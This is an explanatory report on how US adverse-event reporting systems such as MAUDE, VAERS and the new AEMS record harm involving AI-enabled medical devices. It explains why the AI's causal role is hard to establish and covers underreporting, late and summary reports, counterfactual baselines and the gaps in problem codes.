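# Telling AI-caused harm from coincidental harm in adverse-event reporting systems

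## How harm-reporting systems work and what it means to blame the AI

Adverse-event reporting systems collect accounts of harm from people who make, use or receive a product, so that regulators can find dangers that testing before sale missed. An adverse event is a harmful or potentially harmful occurrence during or after use of the product, whether or not the product caused it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects these reports for medical devices, drugs and vaccines, and NASA collects them for aviation. By August 2024, the FDA had authorized about 950 medical devices with an AI component, meaning a part whose output comes from a trained model. When a report involves one of these devices, someone has to work out whether the AI contributed to the harm.

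One report shows how hard it can be to tell whether an AI caused harm. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital patient who had a HeartFlow analysis, a software assessment of the heart's arteries, in January 2019, with a negative result. The patient later developed serious chest pain, a CT scan showed that the earlier result was a false negative, and doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterization. The event was recorded in the FDA's database as an injury. HeartFlow then investigated and blamed an analyst's mistake, not the software.

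That explanation comes from the manufacturer, and it leaves two possibilities open. The analyst may have been correcting the model's output when starting from scratch would have worked better, or the model may have played no part at all. Babic and colleagues report nothing about the case that shows which is true.

### Waiting for reports and looking for harm

The HeartFlow case reached the FDA through a passive reporting system, which relies on others to send in reports. A report exists only if someone noticed the harm, connected it to the product and took the trouble to report it. The connection is harder to make with AI, because a wrong suggestion on a screen leaves no physical evidence such as a snapped wire or a leaking valve.

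In active surveillance, investigators start with a population whose exposure to the product is known and search its records for harm. A hospital could list every scan that an AI tool sorted in a year and check what happened to each patient, including those whose doctors never suspected the tool. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) does something similar for vaccines, using the medical records of large health systems. Active surveillance costs more than passive reporting and covers fewer people, and it tends to find the harms its designers thought to look for. Passive reporting covers the whole country and sometimes reveals a problem that nobody had imagined.

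Some arrangements fall in between. One is MedSun, a network the FDA has run since 2002. It now has over 300 clinical facilities, according to the FDA (2026), and their staff work with the agency to detect and understand device problems. These reporters are recruited and cooperative, but they still have to notice a problem before they can report it.

### Three systems side by side

The FDA's device database is MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) dates from 1990, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a confidential channel for people who work in and around aircraft.

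| | MAUDE | VAERS | ASRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | FDA | FDA and CDC | NASA |
| Who must report | Manufacturers, importers, and facilities such as hospitals | Vaccine manufacturers; health care providers, for listed events | Nobody |
| Who may report | Clinicians, patients, anyone else | Anyone | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others |
| Time limit | Manufacturers: 30 calendar days, or 5 work days in urgent cases. Facilities: 10 work days | Manufacturers: 15 calendar days for serious, unexpected events | None, though prompt filing can protect the reporter from a penalty |
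| Trigger | A death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to; certain malfunctions | For providers, a listed event within a set period after vaccination, whatever its cause | A situation that the reporter thinks endangered safety |
| What the operator warns the data cannot show | How common an event is, how devices compare, or (from reports alone) what caused it | Whether the vaccine caused the event, or how often it happens | How common a problem is across the airspace |

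These systems differ more in what triggers a report than in their warnings. A doctor who sees a listed event soon after a vaccination must report it even if convinced that the vaccine didn't cause it, so VAERS collects coincidences by design. A device report to MAUDE requires someone to suspect that the device played a part. An ASRS report often concerns a near miss, with no injury to explain. A coincidence involving AI would therefore enter a system built like VAERS more easily than one built like MAUDE, and so would a real AI failure that nobody had recognized.

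### The duty to report a device

Nearly all published studies of harm from medical AI draw on reports that manufacturers and hospitals file under the federal device rules (Title 21, Part 803 of the Code of Federal Regulations). Under these rules, titled *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a device "caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury if the harm "was or may have been attributed" to it, or if the device was or may have been a factor. The definition covers failure, malfunction, poor design, manufacture, labeling and user error.

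A possible causal link is enough to meet the "caused or contributed to" standard. The standard also includes user error, which matters just as much for AI. An injury can be reportable whether the surgeon misread a correct output or followed a wrong one, and both kinds of injury are reported under the same phrase.

A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent damage. A device malfunctions when it fails to meet its performance specifications, which include every claim on the label, or otherwise fails to perform as intended. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. This definition of malfunction fits a pump that stops better than it fits an AI model, because software labeled as finding 90 percent of tumors can miss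 one in ten and still meet its specification.

The FDA hears about many injuries through the company whose product is under suspicion. According to the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, manufacturers report deaths, serious injuries and reportable malfunctions to the agency. Hospitals report deaths to both the agency and the manufacturer, but they report serious injuries to the manufacturer alone, unless they do not know who made the device. A physician's office is not a "user facility" under the rules and has no duty to report, which leaves a gap in reporting where small practices use AI tools.

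According to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a manufacturer must report within 30 calendar days of receiving information, from any source, that "reasonably suggests" a reportable event. Some reports come late or bundle many events into a summary. The limit is five days when the FDA has asked for faster reports, or when the company learns that it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The company can learn this from a trend analysis as well as from a single case, which suits AI because its faults may become visible only across many patients.

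The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* quotes the rule that a reporter need not admit, and may deny, that the device caused or contributed to the event. HeartFlow could therefore file an injury report while denying that its software caused or contributed to the injury. On the same page, the FDA warns that establishing a cause is especially hard when nobody has verified the circumstances or examined the device.

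### What the 2026 move to AEMS changed

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace seven databases that together took in about 6 million reports a year and, by the FDA's count, cost $37 million a year to run. *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring* (Boldrick and Fitzgerald, 2026) points out that AEMS is the agency's existing drug database, FAERS, under another name.

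The gain from AEMS is easier access to reports. The FDA used to publish drug reports quarterly and device reports monthly, but it promised to publish everything in AEMS in real time. A MAUDE search covers ten years and returns at most 500 results. AEMS goes back to 1986 and charts whatever fields the user selects, according to *Adverse Events Centralized*, an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

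The FDA's new Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) did not change reporting duties. Device makers must still report the same events, and the FDA kept the same electronic format and destination address, as its *eMDR System Enhancements* explains. For vaccines, AEMS is mainly a new way to view the data. The FDA displays VAERS reports there but still manages VAERS jointly with the CDC, and the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* confirms that the VAERS website, reporting infrastructure and reporting requirements did not change.

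The move also did not make the reports better evidence of cause. The FDA cautions AEMS users that the database contains duplicate, incomplete and unverified reports, that a report does not establish causation, and that the reports cannot be used to calculate rates. CIDRAP added that it was unclear how the agency would check claims it published in real time. Faster publication could even make the problem worse for a while, because readers would have the first report for longer before any follow-up arrived. HeartFlow's explanation, for example, came from an investigation after the event.

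The FDA's pages do not confirm that the device data has finished moving. At the launch, the agency planned to bring in MAUDE by the end of May 2026. It later set the switch for July 27, after an outage of several days. In late July, the FDA's *MDR Data Files* still listed the device data as becoming available in AEMS sometime in 2026. The Capitol Forum, a trade publication, published its *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) on August 18, so MAUDE was still in use. On September 21, eight weeks after the planned switch, the FDA still listed the consolidation as an upcoming change. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), the device center's news list, includes no announcement through September 24 that the consolidation is complete.

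### Three claims about one injury

A device report in any database can support three separate claims. Babic and colleagues distinguish a death that occurs while someone is using a device, a death due to the device, and a death due to the device's AI. The same distinctions apply to any harm, and each successive claim needs additional evidence.

Babic and colleagues found two reports classified as deaths, and both stop at the first level. They concern users of the Dario blood glucose monitor, which shows readings through a phone app. In one case, the family said the death was unrelated to the device. In the other, the user had many health problems, and nothing indicated that the monitor was involved. Under the FDA's instructions, neither report belonged in the death category, which is for cases where the reporter believes the device was or may have been a factor.

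Another Dario user got a wrong result after loading an expired cartridge of test strips. That report reaches the second level because user error counts under Part 803, but it gives no reason to suspect the AI component. In two other reports, the WAVE Clinical Platform, which relays patients' heart data to staff elsewhere, failed to send emergency alerts. These are harder to classify because the product plainly failed, but the cause could have been a trained model, an ordinary programming error or a lost network connection.

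### The counterfactual question

The third claim, that the AI caused the harm, means here that the harm would not have occurred if the same person had used the same device on the same patient without the AI output.

Let Y(a) be 1 if the patient comes to harm when the AI output is a, and 0 if not. We know from the report that Y(actual) = 1. The AI caused the harm relative to an alternative output b if Y(b) = 0. Nobody observes Y(b), because the patient went through the procedure only once.

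In this comparison, "the same person" means an operator with the same skill, training and fatigue on the day, whose actions may still differ. If a doctor looks less carefully because the software found nothing, that lapse is part of the AI's effect and should be included.

"Without the AI output" could mean that the AI was off, that an older version ran in its place, or that the current version gave the correct output. An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose 100 patients have a brain bleed visible on their scans. A radiologist working alone would miss 20 of them. With an AI tool that flags suspicious scans, the same radiologist misses 12. Working alone, the radiologist would also have missed nine of those 12, but would have caught the other three, which were passed over because the tool didn't flag them. Suppose also that the previous version of the tool would have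 flagged five of the 12, and that the radiologist acts on every correct flag.

Compared with no AI, the tool caused three misses and prevented 11. Compared with its older version, it caused five. Compared with a correct output every time, it caused all 12. The counts differ because each comparison uses a different baseline. A hospital deciding whether to use the tool at all needs the first comparison, and a regulator reviewing an update needs the second. The third is useful to an engineer looking for faults to repair, but it is a harsh test of blame because it counts every harm the tool failed to prevent as the tool's fault, even if patients are much safer with the tool than without it.

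All 12 missed patients could lead to reports, and the reports might read exactly alike. Part 803 does not separate these cases either, because the tool "may have been a factor" in all 12 misses, including the nine that would have happened without it. The 11 patients the tool saved would not lead to any reports.

Some products consist of little besides the model. Switching the AI off then means removing the product, so the second and third levels nearly merge and the natural comparison is with ordinary care. It may also be impossible to define a correct output for a single patient. Babic and colleagues describe a model that assigns an 80 percent chance of disease to someone who turns out to be healthy. That prediction could be sound, since one in five such patients should be healthy, and only results from many patients would show whether the 80 percent was right.

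### Why people ask reports to settle causes

A passive system is good at producing signals, which are patterns in reports that suggest a possible causal link and warrant investigation. The FDA publishes quarterly lists of "potential signals" from its drug reports, and the evidence supports little more than that label. But the people who use reports usually have to make decisions. The FDA explains in training material on device reporting that knowing how devices perform on the market helps it determine when to intervene. Intervening requires some view of what caused the harm, and waiting for a better study can leave patients exposed.

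Journalists face a similar problem. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists counted more than 1.7 million injuries and nearly 83,000 deaths "suspected of being linked" to medical devices in the United States from 2008 to 2017. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) repeats this count. The wording is careful, but a reader who remembers only the numbers will think that devices caused all of these injuries and deaths.

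Lawyers at the law firm Mintz (2026) expect that plaintiffs' attorneys could try to build cases on real-time trends in AEMS. Reed Smith, another law firm, advises defendants to point out that anyone who opens the dashboard must first accept a disclaimer about what the data cannot prove, so a plaintiff's expert will have conceded the point before testifying. The concession is real but of limited help to the defense, because a database's inability to establish a cause is not evidence that the product was harmless.

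Reports carry this weight largely because outsiders can get them free, and because they name the product. Manufacturers and hospitals hold most of the records that would answer the counterfactual question (what the model displayed, which version was running, and how many patients had the same procedure without incident). Demand for reports is also spreading beyond medicine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adverse-event reporting as a way to monitor AI after release, focusing on the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Even the second level of attribution will be difficult for those models, because a chatbot has no single intended use against which to judge whether its output is a malfunction.

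## How AI-related harm goes unreported

The FDA can only assess the reports it receives. In the earlier example, the radiologist would have caught three patients' brain bleeds without the AI tool. For one of these misses to appear in the FDA's database, someone has to notice the harm, suspect the tool, think the event reportable, and tell the manufacturer or the agency. The manufacturer then has to file a separate report on time. A case can drop out at any of these steps, and AI makes most of them harder to complete.

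### Noticing the harm and suspecting the tool

Hospitals overlook much of the harm that happens on their own wards. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) found 299 harm events among 770 hospital patients discharged in October 2018, all on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people. The office then surveyed the hospitals about 266 of the events. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that 49 percent of these were missing from the hospitals' incident reporting and surveillance systems. Staff did not consider 46 percent of the missed events to be harm, according to OPEN MINDS's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*.

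A missed diagnosis is harder to notice than a fall or an infected wound because it surfaces late and often at a different facility. If an AI tool misses a brain bleed on a scan, the patient may go home and collapse three days later. The ambulance may go to a different hospital, where the doctors see the bleed and treat it as new. Unless someone there requests the first scan and rereads it, nobody learns of the miss. A missed slow-growing cancer can take years to surface, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model several times.

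Even if somebody rereads the first scan, the obvious explanation is that the radiologist overlooked the bleed, and the AI tool showed nothing on the screen to suggest otherwise. Other software can also fail without any visible sign, and a nurse who never receives an alert has no reason to complain at the time. Philips, for example, recalled heart-monitoring software that interprets ECG data because it did not route cardiac events properly. Citeline, a trade publisher, links the problem to multiple injuries and two deaths.

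Harm from tools that are often and visibly wrong goes unreported for a different reason: users learn to ignore them. A radiologist who sees 20 false flags in a morning stops looking at the flags, but doesn't report them, because no patient has been harmed and closing a window takes less effort than writing to the vendor. When the tool correctly flags a bleed months later and the radiologist passes over it, colleagues see an ordinary human error. Nobody can tell from the reports how often this happens, because the people involved don't write any. Usage figures are misleading too, because they count hospitals that have installed the tool even if their radiologists ignore it.

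### Deciding that it is worth reporting

People may recognize a harm and suspect the product, yet still not report it. The HHS inspector general examined 94 harm events that hospitals had captured in their own systems and found that Medicare or state rules required an outside report for 15 of them. The hospitals had reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. Fifteen is a small number, and a footnote in the memorandum explains that the federal device-reporting rules did not apply to any of these events. The finding therefore gives no reporting rate for devices, but it does show that hospitals failed to report events they knew about and had a duty to report.

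Surveys suggest that health professionals also underreport adverse events involving medical devices. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled studies from several settings and found that about 45 percent of professionals had encountered such an event, while about 17 percent had ever reported one. Results varied widely between studies, and the percentages count people, so they don't give the chance that a given event gets reported. Many staff don't know where to send a report. *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices* describes a survey of intensive-care nurses at one hospital, in which over 66 percent had experienced technical or use errors with devices, but only 2 percent could name the national reporting system.

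*Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents* lists further barriers, among them uncertainty about what counts as an adverse event, fear of blame, and doubt that reporting achieves anything. AI probably makes all of these worse. A single miss doesn't look like a malfunction when the label allows for some. And the person best placed to report the miss is the radiologist who signed the scan report, for whom complaining about the software means drawing attention to a bleed that he or she also missed. (Aviation's confidential channel offers protection from penalties partly to overcome this reluctance.)

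Clinicians who do report harm mostly report it to a company. More than 95 percent of MAUDE reports come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. With AI, clinicians may not know which company to contact, because one firm's model can run inside another firm's scanner or records software.

### AI outside the device rules

For some clinical AI, the maker has no duty to tell the FDA anything. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) goes through the four criteria that such software must meet:

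- It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or published treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

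Software that meets all four criteria need not comply with the FDA's device requirements before or after sale, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The after-sale requirements include the duty to report injuries. The brain-bleed tool analyzes images, so it remains a device. A program that reads a patient's chart and recommends an antibiotic may not be a device, even though the wrong antibiotic can kill.

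On January 6, 2026, the FDA loosened its reading of the third criterion. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave a single, specific recommendation when it could have offered a list of options. The new version drops that language, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), which calls the change "a bit confusing". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency now intends to exercise enforcement discretion when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

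Enforcement discretion is weaker than an exemption because the software may still legally be a device, but the FDA chooses not to hold its maker to the device rules. This makes little practical difference to reporting, since the agency is unlikely to pursue a maker that files no reports. The change also affects software that shows a single recommendation. Errors in this kind of output are the easiest for a doctor to follow, because there is no second option on the screen to raise doubt.

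Hospitals also build models for their own use. The hospital is then both the maker and the user, so there is no outside company to receive a complaint. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed that Congress write separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use, which would neither regulate the models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts supported the plan in RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

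Where no reporting duty applies, the public record depends largely on publicity. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving all kinds of AI, draws on media coverage. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 of its incidents to 21 companies listed in the United States and searched each company's securities filings for the following 12 months. The filings identified four of the incidents. Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so the omissions don't show that any company broke a rule. But securities filings can't be relied on to record an AI harm that falls outside the device rules and that no journalist covers.

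### Late reports

Even when a complaint reaches a device manufacturer, the company may report it to the FDA late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, The BMJ, 2025) compared the date a manufacturer said it learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. The study covered 4,432,548 reports from 3,028 manufacturers, received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71 percent within 30 days, 4.5 percent between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1 percent after more than 180 days. The remaining 15.5 percent had missing or invalid dates.

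BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* opens with a figure of over 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline. That total can only be reached by counting the 685,094 reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports were demonstrably late, and 84 percent of reports with usable dates arrived within 30 days. Some reports were due within five working days, but the database doesn't show which, as MedTech Dive points out, so a few of the reports counted as on time were probably late too.

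Two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months to file. Late reports included 1,004 reports of deaths. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of all late reports. A difference between two products' recent reports may therefore reflect how quickly their manufacturers file.

Becton Dickinson (BD), whose infusion pumps were among the devices with the most late reports, told MedTech Dive that it had not held back customer complaints. After an inspection in March 2020, it reviewed 2 million service records dating back to 2018 and reported what it found. Everhart told AHCJ, an association of health care journalists, that late reports tended to arrive all at once, often in a single month, which suggested that companies "might be sitting on this information, maybe not in a nefarious way". A retrospective review like BD's would produce the same bunching. The study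 could not determine motives, and HealthDay's *Makers Drag Feet Reporting Medical Device Side Effects* (2025) mentions both deliberate withholding and the time companies need to verify events. In an earlier case, Philips accumulated thousands of reports about its breathing machines before notifying the FDA, according to an investigation by ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette.

If BD's explanation is right, a similar problem could arise with AI. AI vendors may hold large logs of what their models displayed, and a vendor that searches them after releasing an update could find hundreds of old failures and report them together. Because the reports would arrive just after the update, a chart by date of receipt would make the old version's failures appear to come from the new one.

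### Events bundled into summaries

Manufacturers can also report many events in one filing. The FDA began its "alternative summary reporting" program in 2000, when about 15 staff members were reviewing thousands of device reports a month. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who proposed the program, told KFF Health News that many reports were so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing" (*Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*). The program let manufacturers of certain devices send a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year, which reviewers could scan for new problems or spikes in known ones.

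Device makers have a reasonable case for summaries. Edwards Lifesciences, which makes heart valves, argued that they prevent duplicate reports of the same event from several sources. Abbott said it learned of some events from a de-identified patient registry, so it could not tell whether it had already reported them. When the FDA proposed a wider program for malfunctions, industry representatives added that grouping similar events would let everyone see trends sooner, according to the National Center for Health Research's *FDA Proposes Allowing Medical Device Makers to Summarize Malfunctions*. The program that followed in 2018 was supposed to save companies time while keeping enough detail for the FDA to monitor devices, according to Citeline's *Makers Of An Array Of Devices Can Now Report Malfunctions In Summaries*.

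The FDA's alternative program for summary reports kept adverse events out of public view. In 2016 the public database received reports of 84 injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the FDA's internal database. The agency ended the program in 2019 and released 5.7 million of the hidden reports. Kenner reports, in an account of a second BMJ study, from November 2026, that the agency still allowed summaries through exemptions it never made public.

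That study examined the summary reports and found that manufacturers increasingly relied on them. In 57 percent of the reports, the manufacturer described an adverse event "without identified device or use problem". In 38 percent, it chose "insufficient information" as the device problem. Eleven percent were wrongly filed as covering a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count. The 57 percent figure is the hardest to interpret, because a manufacturer can choose that description after a careful investigation that found nothing or after no investigation.

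Summary reports work best when the failure is already well understood. Combining a thousand reports of jammed surgical staplers in a spreadsheet loses little information, but combining a thousand reports of missed tumors loses much more, because the misses may have a thousand unrelated causes or a single one, such as an update that made the model worse on images from one brand of scanner. Combined reports could even help find such a fault if every row gave the software version and the scanner, but rows that contain only "insufficient information" are no help.

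A change in filing rules can also look like a change in safety. Medtronic reported about 1,000 malfunctions and injuries involving surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its reporting exemption had ended. The increase alone doesn't show that the staples got worse.

### Reporting probability and its formula

The staples are a case of something more general. The number of reports to expect is

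expected reports = uses × harm probability × reporting probability

where the harm probability is the chance that one use ends in harm, and the reporting probability is the chance that a harm, once it has happened, produces a report. The reporting probability is itself a product, of the chances of getting through each step from noticing to filing. If a case has a 50 percent chance at each of five steps, about 3 percent of harms end up as reports. Perfecting one step would only raise that to about 6 percent.

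Two hypothetical comparisons show how unreported harm affects counts. In each, a hospital network uses an old version of an AI tool 10,000 times, then a new version 10,000 times.

| Comparison | Version | Harm probability | Harms | Reporting probability | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False signal | Old | 1% | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| | New | 1% | 100 | 8% | 8 |
| Hidden harm | Old | 1% | 100 | 2% | 2 |
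| | New | 2% | 200 | 1% | 2 |

Reports could quadruple after an AI system is updated even if the new version is as safe as the old one, because staff had just been trained on the update or the vendor had added a button for reporting problems. Harm could also double without any change in the number of reports. This might happen if the new version explained its answers more persuasively, so that fewer doctors suspected it, or if the vendor had started to file summaries instead of individual reports. The rise in reports about TruDi, a surgical navigation system, after its maker added AI could therefore overstate or understate any change in harm.

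Counts this small also vary by chance. If the expected count is two and events are independent, there is about a 14 percent chance of seeing no reports and about a 5 percent chance of seeing five or more.

Reports and a count of uses aren't enough to estimate how often harm occurs, because the share of harms that gets reported is unknown. Two reports from 10,000 uses fit a harm probability of 1 percent with 2 percent of harms reported just as well as a harm probability of 0.02 percent with every harm reported. Telling these cases apart requires an independent count of harms, which few people have made for devices.

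*Device infections related to cardiac resynchronization therapy in clinical practice* compared one hospital's records with the national device registry for 171 patients with cardiac resynchronization devices, implants that coordinate the heart's contractions. The registry included only nine of the 59 major complications that occurred within a year of the procedure (15 percent), and none of the five deaths that the study attributed to complications. These figures come from a single hospital and a registry rather than a regulator's database, so they may not apply to adverse-event reporting more broadly. Still, these harms were conspicuous and the patients were under specialist care. A bleed that an AI tool failed to flag would probably be recorded even less often.

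For health software, the evidence of underreporting is much weaker because it is only a count of reports. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 reports in MAUDE from 2015 to 2019 under the product codes for standalone software, compared with 5.1 million for all devices. The low count could mean that the software was safe, that it was little used, or that its failures went unrecognized. The figures also predate most of today's medical AI.

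Implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart out of dangerous rhythms and sometimes fire when they shouldn't, seem to have produced a false signal much like the one in the table. The newer type has a lead under the skin, and the older type has one that runs through a vein. *When signals diverge, what MAUDE can and cannot tell us* puts MAUDE reports of inappropriate shocks at 3.5 percent of the newer devices distributed and 0.2 percent of the older ones. Trials and large registries had found comparable rates of these shocks for the two types. If the true rates were equal, a shock from the newer type was more than 17 times as likely to be reported. The commentary attributes the gap to clinicians reporting problems they are unsure how to manage and dealing with familiar ones themselves. Staff are likely to give a hospital's first AI tool the same attention, then report fewer of its problems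 as they get used to it.

### Publicity, lawsuits and duplicates

News coverage can quickly make people more likely to report harm, by prompting them to report old harms or to connect a harm with a product for the first time. Researchers call this stimulated reporting, and *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* lists it alongside underreporting as a limitation of MAUDE. Some of the extra reports will describe harm the product caused that would otherwise have gone unreported, while others will describe coincidences that nobody would have thought to mention without the coverage.

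Lawsuits prompt reports on a larger scale, because lawyers look for injured users and a manufacturer that receives their allegations may have to pass them on. KFF Health News found that eight makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, sent the FDA nearly 12,000 injury reports in 2017 under an exemption for injuries alleged in lawsuits. Zou, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *Safety reporting of Essure medical device*, counted 4,994 reports on a contraceptive implant in the first ten months of 2018. Readers can't tell from such a total how many of the women reported through a lawyer or when they were injured.

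Public reports can also undercount injuries alleged in lawsuits, depending on how the manufacturer files them. The FDA let the makers of the da Vinci surgical robot submit a single report for about 1,400 such injuries, some dating back to 2004, and send the details directly to the agency in a spreadsheet. A count of public reports would have shown one injury, and anyone who found the spreadsheet might have mistaken about ten years of injuries for a sudden crisis.

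Cautious manufacturers also add excess reports. The British regulator, the MHRA, tells them in *Vigilance reporting requirements* to report an incident if they are in doubt, and the American standard of "may have caused or contributed" encourages the same habit. A company that follows this advice will look worse than a competitor that leaves doubtful cases unreported. Duplicates add to the excess, since a patient, a hospital and a manufacturer can each report the same injury. *Thermal products dominate FDA adverse-event reports for electrophysical agents* describes linked records of one event and unverified allegations filed as deaths.

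The formula assumes that there is at most one report for each harm and no reports of harm the product did not cause. Duplicate reports and mistaken allegations violate these assumptions, so the number of reports can exceed the number of real harms even when most real harms go unreported.

Some kinds of device generate far more reports than others. Between May and September 2026, openFDA, the FDA's public data service, counted 158,673 reports of dental implants that had failed to fuse with the jawbone and 9,388 reports of a "computer software problem", a category that covers all software, with or without a trained model.

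## What device reports say about the AI

A reader has to check each field of a device report for information about the AI, and few of the fields provide space for it.

### Event type, product code and narrative

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* lists the main fields of a MAUDE report: the names of the device and its manufacturer, the event type, the dates of the event and the report, and two free-text fields. One describes the event. The manufacturer uses the other to comment on the event or explain how it responded.

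The event type in a device report is death, injury, malfunction or other. It records the outcome but has no place for a cause. The death category also covers deaths whose clinical cause is unknown, according to *Device-related patient outcomes for coronary stents*.

The product code is three letters that identify a type of device. HeartFlow's is PJA, which means "Coronary Vascular Physiologic Simulation Software" according to *FFRct (00853341006008)*, the product's entry in AccessGUDID, a public register of devices. A reader can't tell from this name that HeartFlow uses deep learning to trace the arteries before a physics model calculates the blood flow. The code describes what the product is for, so it doesn't have to change when a manufacturer adds AI.

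That leaves the free text, where mentioning AI is optional. A radiologist who writes that "the software missed a bleed" could be describing a neural network or a program with a badly chosen threshold, and may not know which.

### One software code for programs and models

Reports also carry problem codes. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators agree on common standards, maintains a shared vocabulary of these codes, and a public mapping links the FDA's codes to it. Guidance for manufacturers and hospitals (IMDRF, 2026) illustrates the seven groups of codes with an example. In the example, software that flags suspected pneumonia on chest X-rays does not flag the X-ray of a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease, who gets worse and is admitted to intensive care.

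| Code group | Question | Codes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A | What was the observed problem? | False negative result |
| G | Which component was involved? | Computer software |
| E | What signs or symptoms followed? | Pneumonia |
| F | What were the consequences? | Misdiagnosis, delayed diagnosis and treatment, disease progression, worsening of an existing condition |
| B | How did the manufacturer investigate? | Review of event logs; analysis of information from the user |
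| C | What did it find? | AI training/validation problem |
| D | What did it conclude? | Cause traced to AI training/validation process |

AI appears only under C and D, which the manufacturer supplies. A hospital that reported the missed pneumonia on the day would have coded a false negative from computer software, just as it would for an ordinary program. IMDRF wants the problem codes to be factual rather than speculative, which is sensible because a doctor looking at an unflagged X-ray can't see why the software missed the pneumonia. But this means the manufacturer is the first party able to name the AI in a code.

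The two AI codes are also narrow. In the example, the manufacturer discovers that its training data included too few elderly patients with other illnesses, so a code about training fits. That code would fit much less well if the model had been sound and the radiologist had stopped checking unflagged scans. The best clue in the example is that the problem appeared only in version 2.3, after an update to improve the detection of other conditions. No code covers this, so a later reader would learn it only if someone had written it in the narrative.

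A11, the software category among the device-problem codes, covers "written programs or AI systems", according to Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. The 2026 edition of the vocabulary did not separate the two. The IMDRF release notes (2026) list changes to 43 device-problem terms, including A11, and no new terms.

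Splitting A11 would only partly help, because many AI errors belong under other codes. The missed pneumonia goes under A09, which covers problems with a device's output, and a doctor's misuse of a correct output would go under A23, usage. Ren and colleagues searched for problems with 903 AI devices in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries, and found reports or notices for 77 of them. Software problems were reported for 38 devices, usage problems for 31 and output problems for 26, and a device could have more than one kind. Anyone searching only for the software code would miss many cases in which an AI gave a wrong answer.

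A full set of codes can also contain no information. IMDRF expects at least one code from every group, but each group has a code for "insufficient information", "not yet determined" or something similar. According to the guidance, a manufacturer can therefore submit a correctly coded report knowing only the name of the device. Allowing this is useful because an explicit "unknown" shows that nobody skipped the question. Codes for a pending investigation are not allowed in the final report, but the manufacturer can replace them with "cause not established".

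### Why the reviews count different numbers of reports

No field in MAUDE marks a device as containing AI, so reviewers have to start from a list of AI devices and search for reports on them. The first systematic review took its list from earlier publications and covered reports from January 2015 to October 2021. Babic and colleagues used the FDA's own list of AI devices, as did *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) and Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026).

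| Review | Period of reports | Devices searched for | Reports found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First systematic review | January 2015 to October 2021 | 508 | 266, on 25 devices |
| Babic and colleagues | 2010 to 2023 | AI devices authorized from 2010 to 2023 | 943, under 20 product codes |
| Lin and colleagues | Up to November 2024 | 691 | 489, on 36 devices |
| Reuters | 2021 to October 2025 | 1,357 | At least 1,401 |

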